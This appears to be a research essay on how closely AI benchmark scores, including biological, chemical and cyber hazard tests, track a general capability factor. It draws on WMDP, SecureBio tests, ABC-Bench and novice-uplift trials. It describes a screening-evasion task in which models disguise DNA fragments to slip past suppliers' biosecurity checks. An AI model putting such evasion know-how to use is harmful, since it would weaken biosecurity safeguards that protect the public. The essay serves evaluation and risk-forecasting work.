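A stricter test predicted scores for 27 models, using only data from models released before each one. With five randomly chosen scores revealed, the median error was 4.83 points. This figure also counts the revealed scores as perfect predictions, but it shows the method remains useful when a new model comes out. The error in the original hide-half test was 4.43 points in an updated table from August 2026, which covered 129 models and 253 benchmarks.

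Zeng and Papailiopoulos adapted observational scaling laws to their own table, and the best version had a median error of 5.94 points, against 4.63 for BenchPress. They attribute part of the difference to gaps in the data, since the older method needs a set of benchmarks on which nearly every model has been tested. They also say that the older method remains the better choice for predicting the scores of a model stronger than any in the table, which is often the task in forecasting dangerous capabilities.

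### Benchmarks that are hard to predict

BenchPress predicts scores on a benchmark less accurately when models' scores on it vary widely, when few models have known scores on it, or when no other benchmark correlates closely with it. Removing the other benchmarks in the same category had no detectable effect on accuracy. For example, BenchPress can predict scores on a mathematics test without data from other mathematics tests, as long as another benchmark correlates closely with it.

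Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked for each benchmark's closest match. A typical benchmark had a correlation of 0.97 with its closest match, but this figure is inflated because some pairs share only five models and the researchers picked the highest of more than a hundred correlations. A composite safety benchmark had the weakest match, at 0.62, so the two shared only 38% of their variance. A long-document test had the next weakest, at 0.68. HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, had a correlation of −0.79 with its closest match, meaning that models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. For a test of complicated software commands, predictions were typically off by more than 11 points, even when based on its closest match.

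The clearest test of a dangerous capability in the table is CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce known flaws in real software. It is among the five benchmarks furthest towards the web-research and mathematics end of the second factor, so a prediction based on general capability alone may be systematically too high for some models and too low for others. However, a benchmark needs only eight model scores to enter the table, and the position of any one benchmark is uncertain. None of the table's benchmark categories is devoted to biological or chemical hazards or to persuasion, so we can learn very little from the 4.6-point figure about how well BenchPress would predict scores on those tests.

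A new hazard test would also start with few public scores. In a separate experiment on 23 well-covered benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' scores on the target benchmark they gave BenchPress. With 20 scores, the median error was 4.7 points and the typical 80% interval was 23 points wide. With five, the error rose to 5.8 points and the interval to 32. The penalty on large corrections also pulls predictions for a sparsely tested benchmark towards the model's average standing. BenchPress would therefore tend to treat a new hazard test as an ordinary benchmark until enough results showed otherwise.

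Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that a benchmark may be worth running even if its scores are predictable. Running it can show where a model fails, whether the questions may have been in its training data, and how well it performs on new kinds of data. The predictions also depend on someone having already run the benchmark on other models. BenchPress is least reliable for a model whose pattern of scores is unlike that of any other model in the table, and we would expect a model with one unusually strong dangerous ability to have such a pattern.

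## Is the factor real, or a result of which models are compared?

All these forecasting methods learn from existing models, so their accuracy depends on which models are in the data. Across models released from 2019 to 2025, almost any two tests will correlate strongly, because the newest models are better than the oldest at nearly everything. That correlation is real, but it may not help much in comparing two models released in the same month.

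### Release date

Suppose two benchmarks have nothing in common except that newer models do better on both. If release date explains 60% of the variance in each, the two will still correlate at 0.6. In general, if a and b are the two tests' correlations with release date, and p is the correlation left after removing the date trend from both, then

r = ab + p × √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Krakauer measured these trends for the 19 models in his table that had scores on all five benchmarks. Release date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. Those two trends alone would produce a correlation of 0.58 between the two sets of scores. After Krakauer removed the trends, a correlation of 0.47 remained, so the formula gives a raw correlation of about 0.76.

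Across all five benchmarks, the first principal component explained 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after adjusting for release date. The ten correlations between pairs of benchmarks all stayed positive after the adjustment and averaged 0.71. Release date therefore explains part of the factor's strength in these data, but not all of it.

Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* repeated the exercise on newer models, using July 2026 scores on twelve benchmarks for 96 configurations (a configuration is one model at one reasoning setting). In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance explained by the three factors together, and 59.6% after adjusting for date. But the 95% interval for that change runs from a 5-percentage-point rise to a 33-point fall, so we can't tell how much of the factor was due to date.

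A prediction test gives clearer evidence that general capability is more than a record of when each model came out. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks of economically useful work in turn and tried to predict its scores. Release timing and model scale explained 46% of the variance, while the average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. Three factors explained 81%, but their advantage disappeared with tree-based prediction methods, which fitted worse. The average score would probably explain less of the variance in a hazard test, because the eleven benchmarks included the other three economic ones.

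Adjusting for date also removes real progress, since newer models score higher largely because developers have made them more capable. The raw relationship keeps that progress, so it is the right one for forecasting next year's models, while the adjusted relationship is better suited to comparing two models of the same age.

### Model size

Bigger models also tend to do better at everything. Ryan Kearns examined this in an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using scores for 4,395 freely downloadable models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multiple-choice puzzles ranging from logical deduction to detecting sarcasm. The average rank correlation between the parts was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a logistic curve to predict each score from the number of parameters, and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores.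 The average fell to 0.48. These averages imply that the first component explains at least 66% of the variance before the adjustment for size and at least 51% after it.

Kearns also built a "structured capabilities" model, which lets size influence ability and ability influence scores:

ability = w × log(parameters) + remainder

converted score = loading × ability + error

The converted score is a logit, corrected for the points a model would get by guessing. Each of the five abilities has its own w, and the error term captures effects specific to individual tests.

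A conventional factor analysis of the raw scores had one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. The structured model had no such factor, and Kearns concluded that the dominant one had been a stand-in for scale. Comparing versions of the model casts doubt on that conclusion:

| Version | Shares of the largest factors | Misfit (RMSEA, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
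| Converted scores, size left out | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Converted scores, size included | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor had already disappeared before size was added to the analysis, so adding size cannot have removed it. Converting the scores cannot have removed the overlap between tests either, because the conversion keeps models that score above chance in the same order, and the 0.64 was a rank correlation, which depends only on order. The most likely explanation is that the analysis spread one shared dimension over several correlated factors, as rotation does. When Zhu converted scores to logits and measured the first factor before any rotation, its share rose from 74.5% to 92%.

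Size also explained only 47% of the differences among models on the dominant factor, so more than half of that factor was something else.

All the versions fit acceptably by the usual standard, an RMSEA of 0.10 or less. Including size made the RMSEA slightly worse but improved the AIC, which weighs fit against complexity, by about 3,300 points. This is good evidence that size helps explain scores, as scaling laws already implied, but not that the general factor consists of size.

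Kearns tested the predictions out of sample by holding out each of the 19 parts in turn, calibrating on the 80% of models that scored lowest on that part, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model beat observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 parts, but if each comparison were a coin flip, it would win at least 12 about 18% of the time. One part, "temporal sequences", accounts for 70% of its average advantage. Kearns found no significant difference between the structured model and observational scaling laws (p = 0.64). Both predicted far better than size alone, so benchmark scores contain a lot of information about ability that parameter counts don't.

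### Related models, saturated tests and missing scores

The usual formulas for statistical error treat every model as an independent observation, but models from one family share training data and design, and many start from the same parameters. A table of 60 models made up of five near-copies of each of 12 models would hold only about 12 independent observations. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95% interval of 0.69 to 0.88 with 60 independent models, but 0.42 to 0.94 with 12 models. Kearns's sample of 4,395 includes nearly all the models on a leaderboard from which Ilić and Gignac had earlier discarded 85% as redundant, so its effective size is much smaller.

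Models from the same developer also tend to make similar mistakes. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of grammar and translation, chose its grammar questions by whether they tricked a panel of five models from different developers. The paper then rescored each developer's models on only the questions that had tricked at least two of the other developers' panel models. Scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on an accuracy scale from −1 to 1. The gains persisted without the panel models themselves, so questions that trick one model tend to trick others from the same developer. A developer's models could share a strength or weakness on a hazard test in the same way, and an analyst who counted each model as independent evidence would overstate the evidence.

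A saturated benchmark, on which most models score near the maximum, can lower the observed correlations. If recent models' true success rates on a 100-question test average 95%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, chance adds a standard error of about 2.2 points to each score, so more than half of the variance in scores is noise. If true ability on this test correlated at 0.9 with general capability, the observed correlation would be about 0.61. It would be about 0.85 on a test of the same length where models average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points. A saturated test can still separate old models from new ones, so it may correlate well with other benchmarks across models from several years but poorly among recent models.

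Gaps in the table also cause problems because they depend on release dates. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a LessWrong post, tried to group benchmarks by content but instead grouped those released around the same time, which testers had run on the same models. Epoch AI warns of a similar problem in its own correlations. METR Time Horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Any other benchmark with a similar span will rank such models in much the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a reading test, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

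Every way of handling missing scores can affect the result. Burnham filled in each one with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models, which extends patterns already in the table. Zhu kept only complete rows, which avoids guesswork but reduced the table from 421 configurations to the 96 with scores on the newest tests.

### Range restriction

A correlation falls when we compare only models of similar ability. To see by how much, put general capability x and hazard score y on scales where each has a standard deviation of 1 across all models. The best straight-line prediction is y = rx, and the residuals have a variance of 1 − r². Now keep only a group of models whose general capability has a standard deviation of u. Their predicted scores have a variance of r²u², while the residuals vary as much as before. The new correlation is the spread of the predictions divided by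 the spread of the actual scores:

r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this gives a correlation of 0.27/√0.263, or about 0.53. General capability explains 81% of the variance in hazard scores across all models, but only 28% within the narrower group.

| Correlation across all models | Spread cut to 50% | Cut to 30% | Cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
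| 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.10 |

A comparison of leading models from the same six months could easily cover less than 30% of the full capability range. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 are 52 points apart, while the best models improve by about 7 points in six months.

Predictions for individual models still miss by about 6.5 points, as in the earlier example of a hazard test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.9. But the standard deviation of the predicted scores has fallen from 13.5 points to about 4, so most of the differences among the new models come from the residuals. If we pick two models at random from the full range, the one with higher general capability also has the higher hazard score about 86% of the time, assuming normal distributions. Within the narrow group the figure is 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

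The range of models compared matters because decisions about safeguards usually concern the newest models. Developers already know that a 2026 model is better at hacking than a 2023 one. They want to know whether a new model crosses a threshold, or whether it is more dangerous than a rival's model of the same age. A narrow range of capability doesn't make the threshold harder to predict, but general capability may then be only a modest guide to which of two rival models is more dangerous.

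Comparing a narrow range of models can also make an ability look less tied to general capability than it is. Suppose a hazard test correlates with general capability at 0.9 over five years of models but at 0.5 among this year's. The ability may still depend on the general factor as much as before, because the formula predicts nearly that large a drop from the narrower range alone. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and equally large residuals at every level, so it works better on logits than on raw percentages near 0 or 100.

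### Did the factor weaken after 2024?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in 2023 and early 2024 and then declined. His evidence comes from splitting models by release date and analysing four benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval, within each period:

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
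| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% is large, but the 64% is based on only four models. With so few models, a single correlation of 0.43 between two tests has a 95% interval of −0.91 to 0.98. Krakauer also shuffled the scores within each benchmark to see how large the first component would be by chance. With seven models, it reached about 64% in one shuffle out of twenty, and with only four models it would be even larger by chance. The last row is therefore compatible with anything from no general factor to one as strong as before, and Krakauer acknowledges that his significance test cannot be applied to it.

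The 92% figure is firmer. When the eight models' scores were shuffled, the figure exceeded 61% only one time in twenty, so those models clearly shared a common dimension. Its strength is much less certain, because when a correlation measured across eight models is 0.90, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.53 to 0.98.

The evidence for a decline is stronger when GPQA Diamond is added to the other four benchmarks. With all five, the first component's share fell from 92% in the period to March 2024 to 77% in the next, with seven models in each. Krakauer attributes this to developers specialising, for example in code or step-by-step reasoning. He rules out release date as the cause because each period is short, but he doesn't rule out range restriction. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left less room for models to differ. In the four-benchmark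 data, halving the spread of ability would have lowered the average correlation from 0.90 to about 0.7 with no change in the factor. Reducing the spread to 30% of its original size would have lowered the correlation to about 0.45, close to the value for the last four models.

More recent tables, such as the one by Haznitrama and colleagues, are much larger and still have a dominant first component. In Zhu's 96 configurations, the first component explained 79% of the variance. Because these tables mix models of different ages, they can't show whether one component also dominates among models from a single period. A convincing test would need dozens of unrelated models released within a few months of each other, all scored on benchmarks that none of them has saturated.

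### What could cause the factor?

Even a factor that passes all these checks could have several causes. One possibility is what Burnham calls the "deep" world, where a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated. In that world, developers can only raise this ability, which makes a model better at everything. Early language models seemed to fit this picture, because models trained only to predict web text beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

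In his "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Developers do all of that work because customers want models that can do everything, so the scores rise together. AlphaGo's developers worked on only one ability, and the system was superhuman at the board game Go but could do nothing else.

Shared training data could also explain the correlations. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model that absorbs more of that text will improve on every subject it covers. The correlations would then reflect the contents of the internet as much as any general ability to reason.

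Tests could also correlate because they use overlapping skills. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed this for human intelligence in 1916. If each test draws on a random 73% of a large pool of unrelated elementary skills, any two tests will have about 73% of their skills in common and will correlate at about 0.73, even without any general ability. The median correlation in Epoch AI's data is also 0.73. In a variant called mutualism, the skills start out separate, but improving one improves others, as learning to program might make a model better at logic.

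After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative. He read this as a sign of trade-offs between abilities, but most of it follows from arithmetic. The first component is close to a plain average of the five tests, so each model's five residuals (what remains of its scores after the removal) must add up to roughly zero, and a positive residual on one test must be offset by negative ones on others. That alone forces the mean correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The positive correlations are more informative. For example, the correlation of 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond suggests that those two tests share something beyond general capability. But when he looked at each period separately, that correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.13, with seven models in each period.

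### Telling the explanations apart

Ordinary benchmark scores look much the same under all of these explanations. Burnham counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not seem to carry over to advanced mathematics. He suggests developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but says such training might still generalise well to other tasks.

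One test he proposes is to find an unusual benchmark whose questions no model has seen and check whether scores on it correlate with general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also tend to get more attention, which creates a selection effect.

Training experiments would be more decisive. If a single ability underlies performance on every task, training a model on one narrow skill should also improve its performance on unrelated tasks. If abilities are separate, only the trained skill should improve, and if they overlap, other tasks should improve in proportion to what they share with that skill. Researchers could test the role of data by training equally large models on different collections of text and checking whether each model's strengths reflect the text it was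 trained on. Attempts to delete hazardous knowledge from a model are a version of the same experiment.

Under all of these explanations, hazard scores should rise with general capability as long as developers keep improving everything at once. Burnham expects this broad improvement to continue as long as the investment does.

The explanations predict different results when a developer changes how a model is trained. If one ability drives performance on every task, a model will become better at hazardous biology even if nobody trains it on biology. If abilities are separate, a dangerous ability that few customers would pay for could lag behind general capability, or move far ahead of it if a developer deliberately trained for it. If shared training data explains the correlation, leaving out the relevant text should hold the ability back. If tests correlate because they use overlapping skills,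 a hacking task that relies on ordinary programming should follow general capability more closely than a laboratory task that depends on knowledge rarely written down.

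## Do biological and chemical hazard tests follow general capability?

Scores on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge follow general capability about as closely as scores on ordinary benchmarks do. Scores on harder tests of laboratory troubleshooting have risen as models have improved, but among the leading open-weight models (those anyone can download), the most capable overall are not always the best at virology. The evidence that test scores predict success in a real laboratory is weak.

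### WMDP and the capability score

The most direct evidence comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*. They wanted to know how many tests presented as measures of AI safety were really measuring general capability. Their method has three steps:

1. Run 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which cover common sense, logic, science, medicine, mathematics and general knowledge.
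2. Use the first principal component of the results as each model's capability score.
3. Run the same models on a safety test and calculate the rank correlation between its results and the capability scores.

One of the tests was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 four-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). About 1,270 concern biology, 410 chemistry and 1,990 computer security. Ren and colleagues count a high WMDP score as unsafe, so they print its correlations with general capability as negative numbers. The correlations below reverse the sign, so a positive number means that more capable models tended to score higher on WMDP. The base models are mostly the chat models before chat training.

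| Part of WMDP | Correlation, 26 chat models | Rank variance unexplained | Correlation, 27 base models | Rank variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 23% | 0.925 | 14% |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 34% | 0.908 | 18% |
| Cyber | 0.860 | 26% | 0.884 | 22% |

For comparison, the capability component explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores on the twelve ordinary benchmarks, which implies a typical loading of about 0.84. WMDP scores therefore tracked general capability about as closely as scores on a typical ordinary benchmark did.

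The comparison understates how closely WMDP followed the capability score. The twelve benchmarks were used to define the score, which inflates their correlations with it, while WMDP was not. WMDP's biology section still had a higher correlation with the score than eight of the twelve. The correlation for competition mathematics was much lower than for hazardous biology, at 0.615.

Predictions from capability scores still have a meaningful error, though. When we use a chat model's capability score to predict its place in the biology ranking, we are typically off by between three and four places out of 26. In chemistry, we are typically off by more than four.

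Some of that error probably comes from chat training, since the unexplained share in chemistry was about half as large among base models. Chat training also changes some models' general scores more than others. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B ranked ninth of 27 base models but twelfth of 26 chat models, behind a version of Llama 3 with about a ninth as many parameters.

We shouldn't read much into the differences between subjects. Even with 26 independent models, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.74 to 0.94 for biology and 0.62 to 0.91 for chemistry. But the models aren't independent, since they come from only eight developers and eight of the 26 are Qwen1.5 models that differ mainly in size.

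### Why WMDP follows general capability so closely

One reason is that its questions overlap with ordinary science. To avoid publishing a guide to making weapons, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of the hazardous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed sensitive material. The remaining questions mostly cover specialised but published science, which a model can learn from papers and textbooks.

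The capability score also draws on that kind of knowledge. Its twelve benchmarks include MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and MMLU, which has a virology section. Of the twelve, MedQA correlated most strongly with the score, at 0.897. A model that has absorbed more biomedical text will do better on both MedQA and WMDP, whatever its other abilities.

Model scale is another reason. Ren and colleagues had estimates of training compute for 21 of the chat models, and compute alone had a correlation of 0.911 with WMDP biology. In this sample, compute predicted a model's biology ranking about as well as its scores on twelve benchmarks did. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to models more than 200 times as large, and nearly any test of knowledge would produce a high correlation across so wide a range.

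Capability scores vary only about 30% as much among the seven most capable chat models as across all 26 models. By the range-restriction formula given earlier, a correlation of 0.875 across the full set would fall to about 0.48 among those seven. Even in 2024, general capability would have only moderately predicted which of the best open-weight models had the most knowledge of hazardous biology.

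WMDP is better at showing that a model is harmless than that it is dangerous. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. This trade-off was reasonable when many models scored low, but most current models score high, so WMDP is now little help in judging which of them to worry about.

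### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, has helped build several harder tests. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in virology experiments, such as why a procedure failed. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar problems for pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work and provides a more general comparison.

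Their format is also much stricter than WMDP's. A virology question lists between four and ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the correct ones and no others. Blind guessing scores 25% on WMDP and almost nothing here. If a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a seven-statement question right only 48% of the time.

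Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives results on both kinds of test for four open-weight models from 2025. The Code World Model (CWM) is Meta's model for writing and reasoning about code. BioLP-Bench, in the last column, tests whether models can find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail.

| Model | WMDP biology | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | Virology | BioLP-Bench |
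|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 47.4% | 48.1% | 40.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 41.8% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 38.5% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 12.5% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 32.7% | 31.2% | 23.8% | 17.7% |
| Human experts | – | 33.0% | 31.0% | 22.0% | – |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick are level on WMDP biology, but gpt-oss-120b scores 13 points higher on virology and 9 points higher on BioLP-Bench. The virology gap is only slightly larger than chance could produce, because Meta used 101 questions and each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The BioLP-Bench gap is much less likely to be due to chance, and a forecast based on WMDP would not have predicted it.

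A forecast based on general capability might still have predicted this result. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its high reasoning setting, and Llama 4 Maverick has no such setting. Step-by-step reasoning probably helps more with troubleshooting and many of the newer general benchmarks than with recalling facts. If so, the harder tests could follow a modern measure of general capability more closely than WMDP does.

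The four models also rank in the same order on all three SecureBio tests. This would be very unlikely if the tests measured unrelated abilities, but a general factor or a narrower biology factor would explain it equally well. The shared question format could also explain it, since CWM ranks second on BioLP-Bench, which has a different format.

### The leading open-weight models of 2026

The American developer Reflection AI made a larger comparison in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), testing its Beam model and twelve other open-weight models on newer editions of the same tests. All thirteen scored between 48.3% and 61% on the pathogen test, above the human reference of 31%. The four older models in Meta's report had scored between 31% and 48%. Scores have therefore risen along with general capability, although the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable.

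Within the newer group the picture is different. For eight of the models, Reflection AI also gives scores on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields):

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | Virology | Human pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5% | 46.9% | 50.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 92.6% | 43.6% | Below 52% | 60.0% |
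| GLM-5.3 | 91.7% | 42.3% | Below 52% | Below 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.2% | 40.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.9% | 39.1% | Below 52% | 60.0% |
| Beam | 90.6% | 36.0% | 52.0% | 61.0% |
| Inkling | 87.2% | 29.7% | 55.5% | Below 60% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 87.0% | 26.7% | Below 52% | Below 60% |

The two general benchmarks rank the eight models in the same order. If the benchmarks were unrelated, the chance of this would be about 1 in 40,000, so a strong shared dimension exists even in this narrow group.

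The models rank very differently on the virology test. Inkling is seventh of the eight on both general benchmarks but second on virology, and the three models with the best general scores all do worse on virology than Beam, which is sixth in general capability. The rank correlation between general capability and virology is at most about 0.12, whatever the order of the models that scored below 52%. For the pathogen test, the correlation is between 0.1 and 0.4.

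These low correlations are weaker evidence against a general factor than they look. With only eight models, an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.76. Range restriction could also account for much of the drop. In the earlier example, it lowered a correlation from 0.90 to 0.53, and chance could easily reduce that to 0.12 in a sample of eight models.

Small score gaps may also reflect measurement error. The virology test has 107 text-only questions, so the 5-point gap between Inkling and Kimi K3 is about five questions. The top five models on the pathogen test score within one point of one another, or one question out of 100, although their scores on Humanity's Last Exam range from 36.0% to 46.9%. The pathogen test may be too short to separate them, or some of its questions may have disputed answers, which would hold all strong models to a similar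 score.

Refusals are unlikely to explain why Kimi K3 scores lower than Beam on the virology test, even though the test counts a refusal as a wrong answer. When Reflection AI gave the models 398 biology requests that they should decline, Beam declined 65% and Kimi K3 declined at most 36%.

The more general biology tests fit the general ranking better. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, the top two on both general benchmarks, were also the top two of all thirteen models on molecular biology, with 59.3% and 59.0%. They also came first and second on World-Class Biology, which has 96 research questions that models answer in their own words. Beam scored about 11 points lower than Kimi K3 on molecular biology and 10 points lower on World-Class Biology, but slightly higher on virology and pathogens.

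We would expect that pattern if general capability drives broad biological reasoning while practical virology also depends on what a developer included in the training data. But the evidence comes from a few models with small gaps, and I would want to see the pattern again on a longer virology test before believing it. We have less evidence about chemistry because all these harder tests concern biology.

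### Biology tasks that use software tools

Answering questions about an experiment is different from carrying out part of one. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, gave eight models three practical tasks, each with access to programming tools:

- Fragment Design, in which the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join up into a longer target sequence.
- Screening Evasion, in which it disguises such pieces so that the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders does not recognise them.
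- Liquid Handling Robot, in which it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot assemble DNA.

Human experts scored 33%, 22% and 20% on average, and every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. The experts were at some disadvantage because they had to write code for jobs that biologists usually do with dedicated design software, and some of their errors were programming errors.

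If one ability drove performance on all three tasks, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. Across the eight models, the correlation between Fragment Design and the robot task is about −0.15, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.62, so a fairly strong positive correlation is still possible. Several models also scored close to the maximum on each task, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

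Liu and colleagues regard the reliance on code as the benchmark's main limitation, because a model that can find the relevant biology can do most of the work by programming. Performance on these tasks should therefore follow general coding ability more closely than performance at a laboratory bench would.

Refusals are a bigger problem here than on the question-and-answer tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90%. Only four of the eight models have usable scores, and the missing ones include some of the most capable. Counting refusals as zeros would make hazardous ability appear to fall as general capability rises, while excluding the models that refused would leave too few to detect any relationship. Neither approach would measure what the models could do for someone who got past the refusals.

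The scoring rule can change the ranking too. Reflection AI gave its thirteen models three attempts at each of ten Screening Evasion targets. Beam came eleventh when scored on its average attempt (28%) but fifth when scored on its best attempt at each target (52%). The best-attempt score is arguably closer to the hazard if an attacker can tell which attempt is best, since the attacker can then try several times and keep that result.

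### From test scores to laboratory work

All these correlations are between computer-based tests. Scores on a hazard test could correlate perfectly with general capability and still predict poorly whether a model would help someone in a laboratory.

The skill does carry over to the lab when the task is well defined and a robot does the pipetting. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini write programs for a real liquid-handling robot. A human assistant loaded the materials, told the model which wells held them, and passed back any error messages until the program ran. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because the real procedure forced it to fix errors it hadn't always checked for on its own.

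Results are much worse when a novice has to do the work. Reflection AI asked 20 people without a scientific education to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. They had five hours and only a model to help them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Both models score about twice the expert reference on the pathogen test, yet 17 of the 20 participants scored zero. One person in the Kimi K3 group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

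The trial can't support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Everyone worked with a model, so there is no baseline for measuring help. One success among ten people is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial does show that a high score on a pathogen test doesn't ensure that a typical novice can get a usable plan from the model, let alone follow one.

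The best evidence on physical work is a randomised trial with 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most earlier hands-on studies were short or had ten participants or fewer. The trial's researchers registered their plan in advance, and independent judges assessed the results. Of the participants who could use language models, 5.2% completed the laboratory work, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

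So access to models that beat experts on written biology tests produced no detectable gain in completion. But the percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so they are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, or nearly tripling it. The trial also compared access to mid-2025 models with no access, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would help more.

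Written scores might not carry over to practical work. On a benchmark, an expert has already worked out what to ask and included the necessary details. A novice may not notice that something has gone wrong, or may describe the problem so badly that even an excellent model gives the wrong advice. The novice then has to recognise the right answer and carry it out by hand, which takes some skill that is rarely written down. Better answers don't remove these obstacles, although a more capable model might overcome some of them by asking questions or looking at photographs.

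Small gains are also harder to detect in long procedures. Suppose a procedure has five steps, a novice succeeds at each one 55% of the time, and failing any step ruins the attempt. About 5% of novices will finish. If a model raises the success rate at every step to 60%, about 8% will finish. That is an increase of more than half, but a trial would need roughly 1,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Measuring success at each step would take far fewer people and show which steps a more capable model makes easier.

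## Do offensive cyber tasks follow general capability?

Offensive cyber scores largely follow general capability, but they have risen faster than forecasters expected. Scores on WMDP's cyber questions had a correlation of 0.86 with general capability, but those questions test only knowledge. Researchers can test hacking itself by having a model attack a harmless practice system from start to finish. They have also run some tests on several generations of models, so we can compare forecasts with later results.

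One of those tests is Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four professional competitions.

### Forecasting Cybench from a general rating

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each method starts with either a model's release date or its training compute. It then predicts the score directly, or first predicts a measure of general capability and converts that into a score:

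general rating = c × starting value + d

expected score = σ(e × general rating + f)

They tried two general ratings. One was the first principal component of scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the other was the Chatbot Arena rating.

To test the methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors (root mean square) for leading models, in percentage points:

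| Intermediate step | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| First principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |

Using general capability as an intermediate step improved forecasts from release date, but the results for forecasts from compute were mixed. All six figures are noisy because few models in the sample were leading models when they were released.

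Pimpale and colleagues also measured how well general capability predicts scores when each model's actual values are used instead of forecasts. The typical error was 6.8 points with the principal component, 8.0 with the Arena rating, 10.2 with compute and 14.6 with release date. They left the target benchmark out of the component, so the test is fair. But all six target benchmarks tested ordinary skills, such as mathematics and general knowledge, and none involved hacking.

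A forecast of Cybench scores used release date to predict a model's Arena rating, then used that rating to predict its score. It relied on Arena ratings because nearly every leading model has one. The predicted best score for January 2026 was 55% with a simple set of software tools, or 66% with the best publicly known tools. The actual best score at the end of 2025 was 82%, according to Epoch AI.

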